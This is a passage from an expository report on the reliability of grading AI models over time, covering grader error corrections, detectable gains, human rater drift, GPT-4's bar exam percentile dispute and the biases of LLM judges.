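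A more accurate grader needs less correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so the multiplier was 0.84. The study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that the error rates stayed the same throughout.

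#### When the error rates differ between models

Correcting a pass rate for grader error with old error rates assumes that those rates still apply, which can easily fail when researchers compare two model generations. Suppose a newer model is right 40% of the time, like the old one, but makes subtler mistakes, so the grader rejects only 70% of its wrong answers instead of 80%. If the grader accepts 85% of correct answers from both models, the pass rate rises from 46% to 52%. A researcher who corrects both results with the old error rates will wrongly conclude that accuracy rose by 9 points.

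*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, where an answer key gives the true result. One small model, Gemma 3 12B, was 4.8 points more accurate than another, Qwen 2.5 7B. But an LLM judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, for which the multiplier was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by such small numbers greatly magnifies any mismatch.

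Using separate error rates for each model removed the wrong answer but left an interval from about −64 to +53 points. A better method starts from each model's average on the correctly marked sample and uses the judge's other verdicts only to refine it. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting each model's error rates and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ clearly between models.

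### A change in severity

If one panel grades the old model and another grades the new one, any difference in severity between the panels becomes part of the measured gain, however many answers they grade. Graders can differ widely in severity. In a study included in *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, these differences accounted for 27–33% of the variation in teaching practitioners' ratings of the test items. Larger panels help because strict and lenient graders partly cancel out. Having the same people grade both models' answers, in mixed order and without knowing which model wrote which, is better still.

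### The minimum detectable gain

Researchers can work out before a study how large a gain it is likely to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard calculation for language models:

$$\text{minimum detectable gain} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} \approx 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

The standard error is the typical random error in the measured gain. A measured gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. A true gain of that size would reach significance half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. A true gain 0.84 standard errors larger would reach significance 80% of the time.

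Take two model generations that attempt the same 50 tasks. Each gives one answer per task, and one grader scores each answer from 0 to 1. Because the tasks are shared, differences in their overall difficulty cancel out. Suppose the remaining variation has these standard deviations:

- 0.20 from model by task, meaning that a task may happen to suit one model better than the other
- 0.15 from answer to answer, when the same model attempts the same task again
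- 0.15 from the grader's random error

These inputs are illustrative and don't come from a particular study. They give

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(0.20^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.15^2)}{50}} \approx 0.058$$

The minimum detectable gain is 2.8 times this, or about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

Now suppose that each generation has a new panel of three graders, who share the tasks equally, and that severity varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error becomes

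$$\sqrt{0.058^2 + \frac{2 \times 0.05^2}{3}} \approx 0.071$$

This raises the minimum detectable gain to about 20 points. Adding more tasks can't bring it below 11 points, because the new term doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

| Design | Same graders for both models | New panel of three for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one answer each | 16 points | 20 points |
| 50 tasks, four answers each | 13 points | 17 points |
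| 200 tasks, one answer each | 8 points | 14 points |
| Unlimited tasks | 0 points | 11 points |

A true gain of 10 points would be statistically significant in about 40% of studies that use the same graders throughout, and in fewer than 30% of those that use new panels. If such a study found no gain, the 95% confidence interval would be ±11 points with the same graders and ±14 points with new panels, which is too wide to conclude that capability had plateaued.

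Adding the generations in between helps only slightly. If five equally spaced generations attempt the 50 tasks, with the same graders throughout, fitting a straight line to their scores can detect a total rise as small as about 15 points, compared with 16 when using only the first and last generations. A 15-point total rise is less than 4 points per generation, which is too small for any single comparison in this design to detect reliably.

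Machine-scored tests also have error bars. For a hypothetical test of 198 questions, Miller calculates that the smallest detectable gain is 13.2 points when models answer each question once and 7.5 points when they answer each ten times. Questions that share material provide less information than the same number of independent questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large.

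#### Estimates from real graders

Anand measured these sources of error for LLM judges, using 350,000 scores on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges differed in which models they favoured, so using one judge for every model didn't remove the problem. With a single judge and unlimited questions, two models' scores would still have had to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the question set, for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting a difference would require a gap about 1.4 times as large.

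The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points on the same scale. Seventeen of the comparisons used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and all 17 found improvements smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest that a single judge could detect with the benchmark's usual 80 questions. The improvements may have been real, but one comparison with one judge could not establish them.

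A careful study today would probably face lower thresholds than Anand's. The nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one, and all used a generic rubric. Using MT-Bench's own instructions and reference answers, with a scale from 1 to 10, reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring them, one judge was enough, although the order of the answers affected the result.

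A small pilot study can provide these estimates for a new test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes how to measure the variation from test items, prompt wording and repeated runs, then project the standard error for different designs. A researcher can then see whether extra money is better spent on more tasks or more repeated runs.

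Even a small error in scores can hide differences between models if the test barely separates them. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied small language models trained on 25 different collections of text. They defined signal as the spread of scores between models, and noise as the variation in one model's score over the last stages of training. They checked how often the ranking of two small models on a benchmark matched the ranking of larger models trained on the same texts. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings matched, while neither measure alone predicted this well. Some subsets with fewer than half of a benchmark's questions also gave better predictions than the whole benchmark. For a rubric-graded test, replacing tasks on which every generation gets similar scores may therefore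 help more than making the graders slightly more consistent.

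## Changing standards: what essay marking has learned

Using the same graders for every model generation keeps the standard fixed only if those graders don't change how they grade. Exam boards have long faced this problem, because they mark new essays every year and want comparable results. Grader drift is a change over time in how graders apply an unchanged rubric. Rubric drift is a change in the criteria, or in what people take them to mean.

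Graders may become stricter or more lenient with experience. They may also compare each essay with the ones they have just read, so that an average essay looks better after five poor ones than after five good ones. A change in how they interpret a criterion is harder to notice. A 5 on the GRE essay, for example, requires well-developed analysis. A grader might at first count any fluent, neatly organised essay as well developed, but after reading hundreds of such essays by AI, start looking for an original argument before giving a 5.

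Either kind of drift adds to the measured trend or subtracts from it. If a model's essays improve by 0.2 points per generation while graders become stricter by 0.2 points, the scores stay flat. If the graders become more lenient by the same amount, progress looks twice as fast as it is.

### How far graders drift

*Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) measured drift on an ETS licensing test for teachers. The test has 80 multiple-choice questions and seven written answers, which make up about 30% of the total score. ETS had used each of two complete editions twice. For each edition, the second set of graders also marked answers from more than 500 people who had taken it the first time.

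| Average total score | Edition A (out of 114) | Edition B (out of 113) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier candidates, original graders | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| Earlier candidates, new graders | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| Later candidates, new graders | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| Apparent change between candidates | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Change with the same graders | −0.5 | +0.9 |

The new graders were 0.84 points stricter on edition A and 0.72 points more lenient on edition B. These shifts are each only about 8% of a standard deviation, but they account for more than half of the apparent fall on edition A and about 40% of the apparent rise on edition B. A shift that size would also hide more than half of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in the large GRE study. Liao and colleagues warn that several shifts in the same direction could add up to a substantial change. Five shifts like the one on edition A would lower scores by about 4 points,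 or 0.4 standard deviations.

Other programmes have found less drift. *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) followed graders across several rounds of a school testing programme. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, and graders became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter about some traits and moderately more lenient about others. The combined effect was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide, according to Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*.

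Opposite shifts in how graders score different traits can cancel out in the total, but that doesn't help someone who tracks only one trait, such as organisation. Large testing programmes also train and monitor their graders, so a company that hires a few contractors for each model release may see more drift than these figures suggest.

### Trend scoring

The regrading in the ETS study is called trend scoring. The organisers keep a random sample of old essays, known as anchor responses, and mix them into the new marking session so that graders can't tell which are old. These essays haven't changed, so any consistent difference between their old and new marks comes from the graders. The organisers then adjust for the difference, in the simplest case by subtracting it from the new scores.

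ETS works out a separate adjustment for each total score because subtracting the same amount from every score is not always enough. On edition A, the new graders were stricter mainly with candidates in the middle of the range, and on edition B they were more lenient mainly with weak ones.

Regrading is expensive, so Liao and colleagues tested two ways to save money. Having one person regrade each old answer instead of two worked well, typically differing from the full procedure by 0.3 points or less. Skipping the regrading and using the multiple-choice questions as the link typically produced errors of 0.6 to 0.8 points, and ETS considers an error above half a point large for this test. This second method assumes that candidates' written answers improve or decline in step with their multiple-choice answers. Researchers studying AI can't assume this, because they want to know whether the two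 abilities are improving together.

The choice of old essays to regrade matters too. As an extreme case, suppose graders assign scores at random, giving 90% of essays a 2 and 10% a 1. A researcher picks 50 old essays that got a 1 and 50 that got a 2, so their average is 1.5. When the essays are regraded, about 90 of the 100 get a 2 and the average rises to about 1.9. The graders appear to have become much more lenient, although they grade the same way as before.

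In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) simulated this problem. The usual statistical test gave far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of essays at each mark, but worked properly when it matched the original spread of marks. Matching the spread can leave very few essays at the rarer marks, which makes it hard to see where graders are going wrong. The paper's solution works with any mix of essays, but it requires a second mark from the original session. It compares that second mark with the new one among essays that had the same first mark.

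An AI company could make the same mistake by regrading only the old answers it had chosen to show off. Some of those answers probably got lucky marks the first time, so their marks would tend to fall, and the company might wrongly conclude that its graders had become stricter.

### Many-facet Rasch models

A many-facet Rasch model estimates each grader's severity along with the ability of each candidate. It is an item response model with an extra term for the grader:

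$$\log\frac{P(\text{mark } k)}{P(\text{mark } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the person or AI model, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the task, $\alpha$ is the grader's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the step, or how hard it is to move up from mark $k-1$ to mark $k$. The formula subtracts severity, so a strict grader has a positive $\alpha$.

Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1, the task has a difficulty of 0 and the step from a 4 to a 5 is 0.5. For a lenient grader with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1, so an essay given either a 4 or a 5 gets the 5 about 73% of the time. For a strict grader with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are 0, so such an essay gets the 5 half the time. Once the severities are known, the same ability can explain both results.

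Estimating graders' severities requires some overlap in what they mark. If one panel marks only the old model and another marks only the new one, adding 1 to both the second panel's severity and the new model's ability leaves every prediction unchanged, because $(\theta + 1) - (\alpha + 1) = \theta - \alpha$. The scores would look the same whether the new model was better and its graders stricter, or neither. To separate ability from severity, some graders must mark both models, or both panels must mark some of the same essays. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) examined whether shared benchmark essays could link graders and improve the detection of drift.

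The basic Rasch model also assumes that each grader's severity stays constant. It measures graders relative to one another, so if they all become stricter, it misses the change and the newer AI models seem less able. Analysts can treat the same person in two years as two graders, but then they need anchor essays to link the years. A Rasch model therefore makes better use of regraded essays but can't replace them. Modeling graders who are lenient only with weak candidates, like those of edition B, requires extra terms, and each one takes more data to estimate.

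### Comparative judgment

In comparative judgment, graders only decide which of two essays is better. Analysts combine many of these decisions into a quality score for each essay, the way Arena turns votes into Elo ratings. The same grader judges both essays in a pair, so the grader's general strictness cancels out.

Comparative judgment assumes that all the judges share roughly the same idea of quality. Suppose that judges in 2023 mostly preferred the more fluent essay and judges in 2026 mostly prefer the more original one. A model that had become more fluent but no more original would have improved a lot by the 2023 standard but not at all by the 2026 one. Having the 2026 judges repeat some of the 2023 comparisons would reveal the change in standards. The method also doesn't determine whether either essay is good enough to pass, unless the comparisons include some essays of known standard.

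### The missing national writing results

Regrading can't make a trend valid if the test conditions have changed. They changed for the writing test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which measures what American schoolchildren can do. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency in charge, gave the test on laptops in 2011 and on tablets with attached keyboards and different software in 2017.

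NCES thought the new device might matter, so in 2017 it also tested some eighth-graders on laptops. According to NCES's *2017 Writing*, students who used tablets in the main 2017 test did worse than students on laptops in either year. The difference from the 2017 laptop group suggests that the device had an effect, but NCES concluded that it couldn't tell whether the device explained the whole difference or students' writing had also changed.

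NCES also had no earlier full digital test to compare the fourth-grade results with, only a laptop pilot from 2012. The broad patterns were similar, but data on typing speed, answer length and students' familiarity with the devices suggested that the format may have affected the scores.

In 2017, NAEP tested the writing of about 23,900 fourth-graders and 23,200 eighth-graders, and planned to publish the results in late 2018. NCES never released the data because it couldn't separate the effect of the testing device from students' performance, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The next writing test was originally planned for 2032.

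NCES doesn't name grader drift as a cause. Even if its graders had re-marked every 2011 essay, NCES would still have been comparing essays written on laptops with essays written on tablets. Testing tens of thousands of students didn't fix this, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

NAEP's reading test also moved to tablets in 2017, but its trend line continued. NCES's *About the NAEP Reading Assessment* explains that the agency linked the paper and digital results through shared questions and comparable groups of students. Unlike NCES, which can't go back and retest the eighth-graders of 2011, AI researchers can give an old model a new test, with the same prompt, reasoning time and web access as a new model, provided that the old model's developer hasn't withdrawn it.

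### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

Percentiles can change without any change in the work or the grading, because they depend on who else took the exam. David Miller (2021), the chief reader for AP English Literature, reported that 18.8% of students got a 1 and 37.3% got a 2 in 2021, so a 2 covered roughly the 19th to the 56th percentile. By 2024, a 2 covered only about the 11th to the 28th, based on figures in the *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (Price, 2024). We can't tell from these figures alone whether the students had improved or the grades had become easier to get. OpenAI placed GPT-4's grade of 2 between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, but the same grade could have been average in 2021.

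The best-known dispute over a percentile concerns GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in most US states. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave it 297 points out of 400, well above the 270 that is enough to pass in most of those states. OpenAI's advertised 90th percentile seems to come from a footnote in the paper's March 2023 draft, where Katz and colleagues wrote that an online chart put the score near that level.

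In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) found that the figure matched a chart for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019. Most people who take the February exam have already failed in July, and they tend to score much lower. He compared GPT-4 with other groups, using its reported scores:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
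| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, not the 45th, for GPT-4 among people who passed. The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. For the essay figure in the last row, he counted everyone who scored at least 135 out of 200 on the essays. This group differs slightly from the people who passed, since a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weaker essays.

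The comparison group also changes the apparent size of the improvement. GPT-3.5 scored 213 points, 84 fewer than GPT-4. Its score was at about the 2nd percentile in February, the 1st in July and the bottom among people who passed. The 84-point gain therefore raised the percentile by 88, 67 or 45 points. On the essays alone, the increase ranges from 68 percentile points against February test-takers to 15 against people who passed. If OpenAI had used the February chart for one model and the July chart for the next, a better model could easily have received a lower percentile.

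#### Who graded the essays

Martínez also questioned the essay scores. Official bar graders get a detailed guide to each question, train together and first mark 30 practice essays to agree on a standard. Two of the researchers who ran the test, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded GPT-4's essays without a formal rubric. They compared the essays with good answers published by Maryland's bar examiners, who do not say what marks those answers received. The initial grading wasn't blind. If the graders gave nine points too many out of 200, GPT-4's essay score would drop from the 48th percentile of July test-takers to the 31st.

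Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the official grading process. They say they debated each score, tried to err on the low side, and showed samples to other reviewers, whose assessments were as high or higher. The average score they gave on the six main essay questions rose from 3.0 out of 6 for ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5, to 4.2 for GPT-4. They describe specific legal mistakes behind the lower marks. On a question about expert testimony, for example, GPT-4 covered all four requirements of the federal rule, while ChatGPT left one out. Differences like this make a real improvement likely, even if the exact scores are uncertain.

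Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point resolves the objection to comparing GPT-4 with the February group. Cautious essay marking affects GPT-4's score, but the dispute is over how its 297 points rank against other people's scores. Martínez's July chart is also from before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain the difference between the 90th and 68th percentiles. GPT-4 passed either way, but the July comparison is fairer.

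### Drift when people grade AI

Standards can also change within a single study. Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people revise their criteria while grading model outputs. Someone grading summaries, for instance, might not think to penalise invented quotations until one turns up. If they have already graded the old model's summaries and are now grading the new model's, only the new model loses marks for this fault. The revised criterion may well be better, so the solution is to keep the revision and regrade everything under the final criteria. Shuffling the two models' answers together also helps, because the change then affects both models.

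To compare models across years, researchers can save a random sample of each model's answers and regrade it alongside the next model's. If an essay's mark typically changes by half a point between two gradings, they need about 200 old essays for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point shift in standards, since $(2.8 \times 0.5 / 0.1)^2 = 196$. GPT-4's average lead over GPT-3.5 in the large GRE study was 0.11 points, so a much smaller sample could miss a shift big enough to cancel it. Graders may also recognise an older model by its style, and then the regrading is no longer blind.

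Experts might also expect more of newer models. A lawyer who was impressed in 2023 that a model could write a coherent memo may now take coherence for granted and notice only the weak argument. Higher expectations could explain flat expert ratings, but the exam data can't show whether this happens, because they concern students. METR found no such drift among its maintainers, but that was within one study, and the maintainers didn't know which model had written which patch.

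Researchers could test the idea directly by giving experts the same set of answers, telling a random half of the experts that an old model wrote them and the other half that the latest model did. If the second group gave lower marks, the label alone would be making the experts stricter. Regrading old answers without labels would instead test whether the experts' general standard had risen over the years.

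## Language models as graders: agreement and bias

Human experts are hard to bring back each time a new model comes out. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions graded by human experts, acknowledges that adding newer models becomes less feasible as the organisers lose access to the original experts. A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply and do so again when the next model is released.

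To use an LLM judge, researchers put the task, the grading instructions and the answer into a prompt and ask for a mark. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 that it was teaching a university course and gave it an exam question, the official solution and an answer to grade. They asked it to assess the answer's accuracy and completeness, then choose one of four grades from "wrong answer" to "correct", which they converted to 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers, and the judge often writes out its reasons before choosing between them.

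### Grading law exams

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's grades with those of professors at top-30 US law schools. The model was GPT-5, according to *Dan Schwarcz* (2026), a University of Minnesota Law School news item about one of the researchers. It regraded final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations, sometimes with little guidance and sometimes with a detailed rubric. With a detailed rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that the model's grades sometimes matched a professor's original grades almost as closely as the professor's own later regrading did.

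This makes GPT-5 a plausible second marker for a class of students, but separating two strong AI models is harder. If the professor's grades have a standard deviation of 10 points, and GPT-5's grades are the professor's plus random error, a correlation of 0.93 implies errors of about 4 points. Among exams whose grades have a standard deviation of only 2 points, errors of that size would lower the correlation to 0.45. If two AI models each wrote one exam and one exam deserved 2 points more, GPT-5 would rank them correctly about 64% of the time.

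Grading more exams would not remove a bias towards one model's habits. Students write in many different ways, so a judge's biases raise some grades and lower others, which looks like noise in the correlation. But an AI model's answers share many habits, so the same bias can shift all of its grades in one direction.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much a judge's errors could distort model comparisons based on pass/fail verdicts. In the worst case, a judge that grades 85% of each model's answers correctly could make all its mistakes in favour of one model and against the other, reversing the order of two models almost 30 points apart. Guaranteeing the right order for models 2 points apart would take more than 99% agreement with the correct verdicts. Real judges' errors are rarely this one-sided, but the agreement rate alone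 can't rule it out.

### HealthBench and its physicians

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, the judge has a narrower task. Physicians wrote criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid, each with a point value, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is the share of available points that the answer earns.

To check the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on 34 criteria that many of the conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55–75% of the time, the same range as agreement between physicians. Its macro-F1 was 0.709 out of a possible 1. Macro-F1 averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that physicians considered met and those they considered unmet. A grader that always answered "met" would be right about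 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the check on a sample in 2026 and got 0.707.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences in how strict individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 82% was specific to the case. This is fairly good news for measuring trends, because case-by-case disagreements tend to average out over thousands of verdicts. But physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones, which may be where two strong models differ.

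The check also leaves out most of what produces HealthBench's trend. OpenAI reports these scores for three of its models, including HealthBench Consensus, which uses only the shared criteria:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.0% | 41.8% | 59.8% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 88.7% | 91.5% | 92.8% |

From GPT-4o to o3, the full HealthBench score rose by 28 points and the Consensus score by 4. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, which reused HealthBench's rubrics, 85% of the criteria were written for a single conversation. The comparison with physicians therefore covers the Consensus criteria, on which these models barely differ. The 28-point rise is still probably a real improvement, since misgrading usually shrinks a gain unless the judge's mistakes favour the newer model.

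### One upgrade, two graders

In a 2024 study, Borges and colleagues had people and GPT-4 grade the same answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, but the study shows directly whether the choice of grader changes the measured gain from one model to the next. Teaching staff from 11 courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, graded 3,732 answers without knowing which model had written them. Half the answers came from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and half from one that told the model to check its first attempt.

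| Prompt | Grader | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Teaching staff | 53.7 | 63.5 | 9.8 |
| Step by step | GPT-4 | 60.2 | 70.9 | 10.7 |
| Self-checking | Teaching staff | 56.7 | 68.3 | 11.6 |
| Self-checking | GPT-4 | 58.4 | 67.7 | 9.3 |

The paper reports the first average as 57.7, but its figures for the 11 courses average 53.7. The higher number would cut the staff's gain to 5.8 points and make GPT-4 look like a much more generous judge of progress. With the correct average, both graders found a gain of roughly 10 points under either prompt, and the remaining differences between them are small compared with the variation from course to course.

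In software engineering, GPT-4 was far more lenient than the staff. With the step-by-step prompt, it gave the two models 72.9 and 85.9, while the staff gave them 47.9 and 62.2. Because it was lenient to both models, the gain between them was almost the same, 13.0 points by GPT-4's grades and 14.3 by the staff's. The gains matched less closely in other courses. In semiconductor properties, the staff's grades showed a gain of 7.7 points and GPT-4's showed almost none, so GPT-4's grades alone would have shown a plateau.

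### Repeatable judges that are still biased

A judge that gives the same verdict every time may be repeating a mistake. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured repeatability by showing a judge the same pairs of answers several times, and position bias by showing each pair in both orders. A judge without position bias should choose the first answer half the time.

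Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability of any judge, at 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, favouring one position about 69% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and favoured one position 62.5% of the time. Position bias was negligible in some judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4, one of the newest models, favoured one position about 58% of the time.

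Whether language models seem to be getting better at judging depends on the test. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, chance-corrected agreement (kappa) rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, where the judge has to match human preferences, the same three models scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. Norman and colleagues attribute the flat scores to MT-Bench itself, on which all 21 judges score within a narrow range. People's preferences also vary, which limits how well any judge can predict them.

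In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 answers ten times on each of several measures. The 95% confidence intervals for its average marks were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in a ranking of 39. They therefore recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers. A new generation of models may improve by much more than this gap, in which case the same judge could still detect the gain.

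Scores for the same answers varied two to four times as much between three judges (GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3) as between repeated runs of one judge. This was partly because the judges applied the criteria differently. When grading faithfulness to a source document, GPT-4o Mini required each causal link to be stated outright, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. The three judges agreed more on the factual correctness of short answers than on that of summaries, which leave more room for interpretation.

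### How each bias bends a trend

Position bias can distort a trend in either direction. Suppose people prefer a newer model's answer 70% of the time, and a judge decides 38% of pairs by position alone, enough to produce a bias as strong as Qwen 3 8B's, and the rest as people would. The newer model would win 81% of the time from the favoured position and 43% from the other, so a real improvement could look like a decline. The usual control is to run every pair in both orders and average the results. The average here is 62%, which correctly favours the newer model but understates how often people prefer it, because the pairs decided by position count as draws.

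A judge's preference for long answers exaggerates progress if newer models write more. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference, with correlations between length and verdict of about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges. Studies from 2023 had found much larger effects. The new result comes from one set of instructions on MT-Bench, and the researchers warn against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere. Where it remains, analysts can estimate statistically which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length.

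Longer answers can also score higher without any bias in the judge. About 70% of the HealthBench criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe content that an answer should include, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. Some of that content is useful to patients, but an answer padded with every possible precaution could also score higher. Comparing models at a fixed answer length would show how much of the rise in scores depends on longer answers.

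Layout also affects judges' decisions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on answers rewritten in ways that shouldn't affect the mark, such as adding blank lines, changing the indentation or paraphrasing. The judges were much less stable when marking school essays from 1 to 6 than when giving yes/no verdicts about harmful content. On the essays and one of the two yes/no tests, layout changes reduced stability more than paraphrasing or changes in length did. Each test had only ten items, so the exact rates are uncertain, and the results don't show which layouts the judges favoured.

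Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges preferred answers containing lists, regardless of quality. Such a judge would exaggerate progress while models were learning to format their answers well. Once every model writes polished answers, the trend may flatten. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts without reference answers and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for better reasoning to raise them. Removing the formatting before grading and giving the judge a reference answer should both reduce these distortions.

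Some judges also favour their own answers, or those of related models. A judge that favours its own generation's style will understate later progress if it is an old model and overstate progress if it is one of the newest. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant self-preference in their three judges, but they had only 40 answers from each judge's own model, so they could have missed a modest effect. In the EPFL study, GPT-4 graded its own answers against GPT-3.5's and didn't consistently find a larger gain than the staff did. A common precaution is to use a judge from a different company, or to average the scores of judges from several companies.

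### Judges weaker than the models they grade

Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every bias and correct for each one. The alternative is to have people mark a small sample and use it to correct the judge's average:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{judge's average} + \text{average of (human mark} - \text{judge's mark)}$$

The last term comes from the answers that both have marked. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a similar sample to estimate the judge's error rates. Either way, the judge is useful only if it reduces the number of human marks needed. Dorner and colleagues proved that the judge's verdicts can stretch the human sample by a factor of at most

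$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are. The factor is then at most 2, so 500 human marks and unlimited verdicts from the judge are worth no more than 1,000 human marks.

This happens because a strong model makes few mistakes and a weaker judge makes more. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge misgrades 15% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. The judge will reject 135 correct answers and 85 incorrect ones, so most of its rejections are wrong. Here $\rho^2$ is about 0.26, and 100 human marks with the judge's help give about the same precision as 135 without it.

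Without a correction, a weak judge can make progress look like decline. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. An older model gets the same 80 right and 5 more, for a true score of 85. A newer one gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95. The judge marks wrong any answer that differs from its own, so it rejects each model's extra correct answers and accepts its wrong ones. It therefore gives the older model 95 and the newer one 85.

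Real models don't improve this neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, the ranking of the top ten models changed considerably, even though 79% of those answers were correct. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a model as a judge more than halved the number of human marks needed only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

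The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. HealthBench's judge can check a treatment against the criteria if a physician has written the right one into them, and the EPFL judge had the official solution. A judge of open-ended research or legal strategy often has neither kind of reference. Even with a good rubric, an answer may be better than anything the rubric's writers expected.

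In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on mathematics answers from older, weaker models, then had them judge answers from newer, stronger ones. The judges compared a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so they couldn't succeed by recognising the better model. Across three judge models and three training methods, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the newer models' answers.

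Retraining the judges on newer answers improved their accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so unfamiliarity with those answers was part of the problem. The judges were fairly small and had specialised training, and the leading general-purpose models may adapt better. Still, if researchers keep a judge unchanged so that scores stay comparable, it may become less accurate as the models it grades improve, which would usually make later gains look smaller.

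## Replacing the grading model partway through a trend

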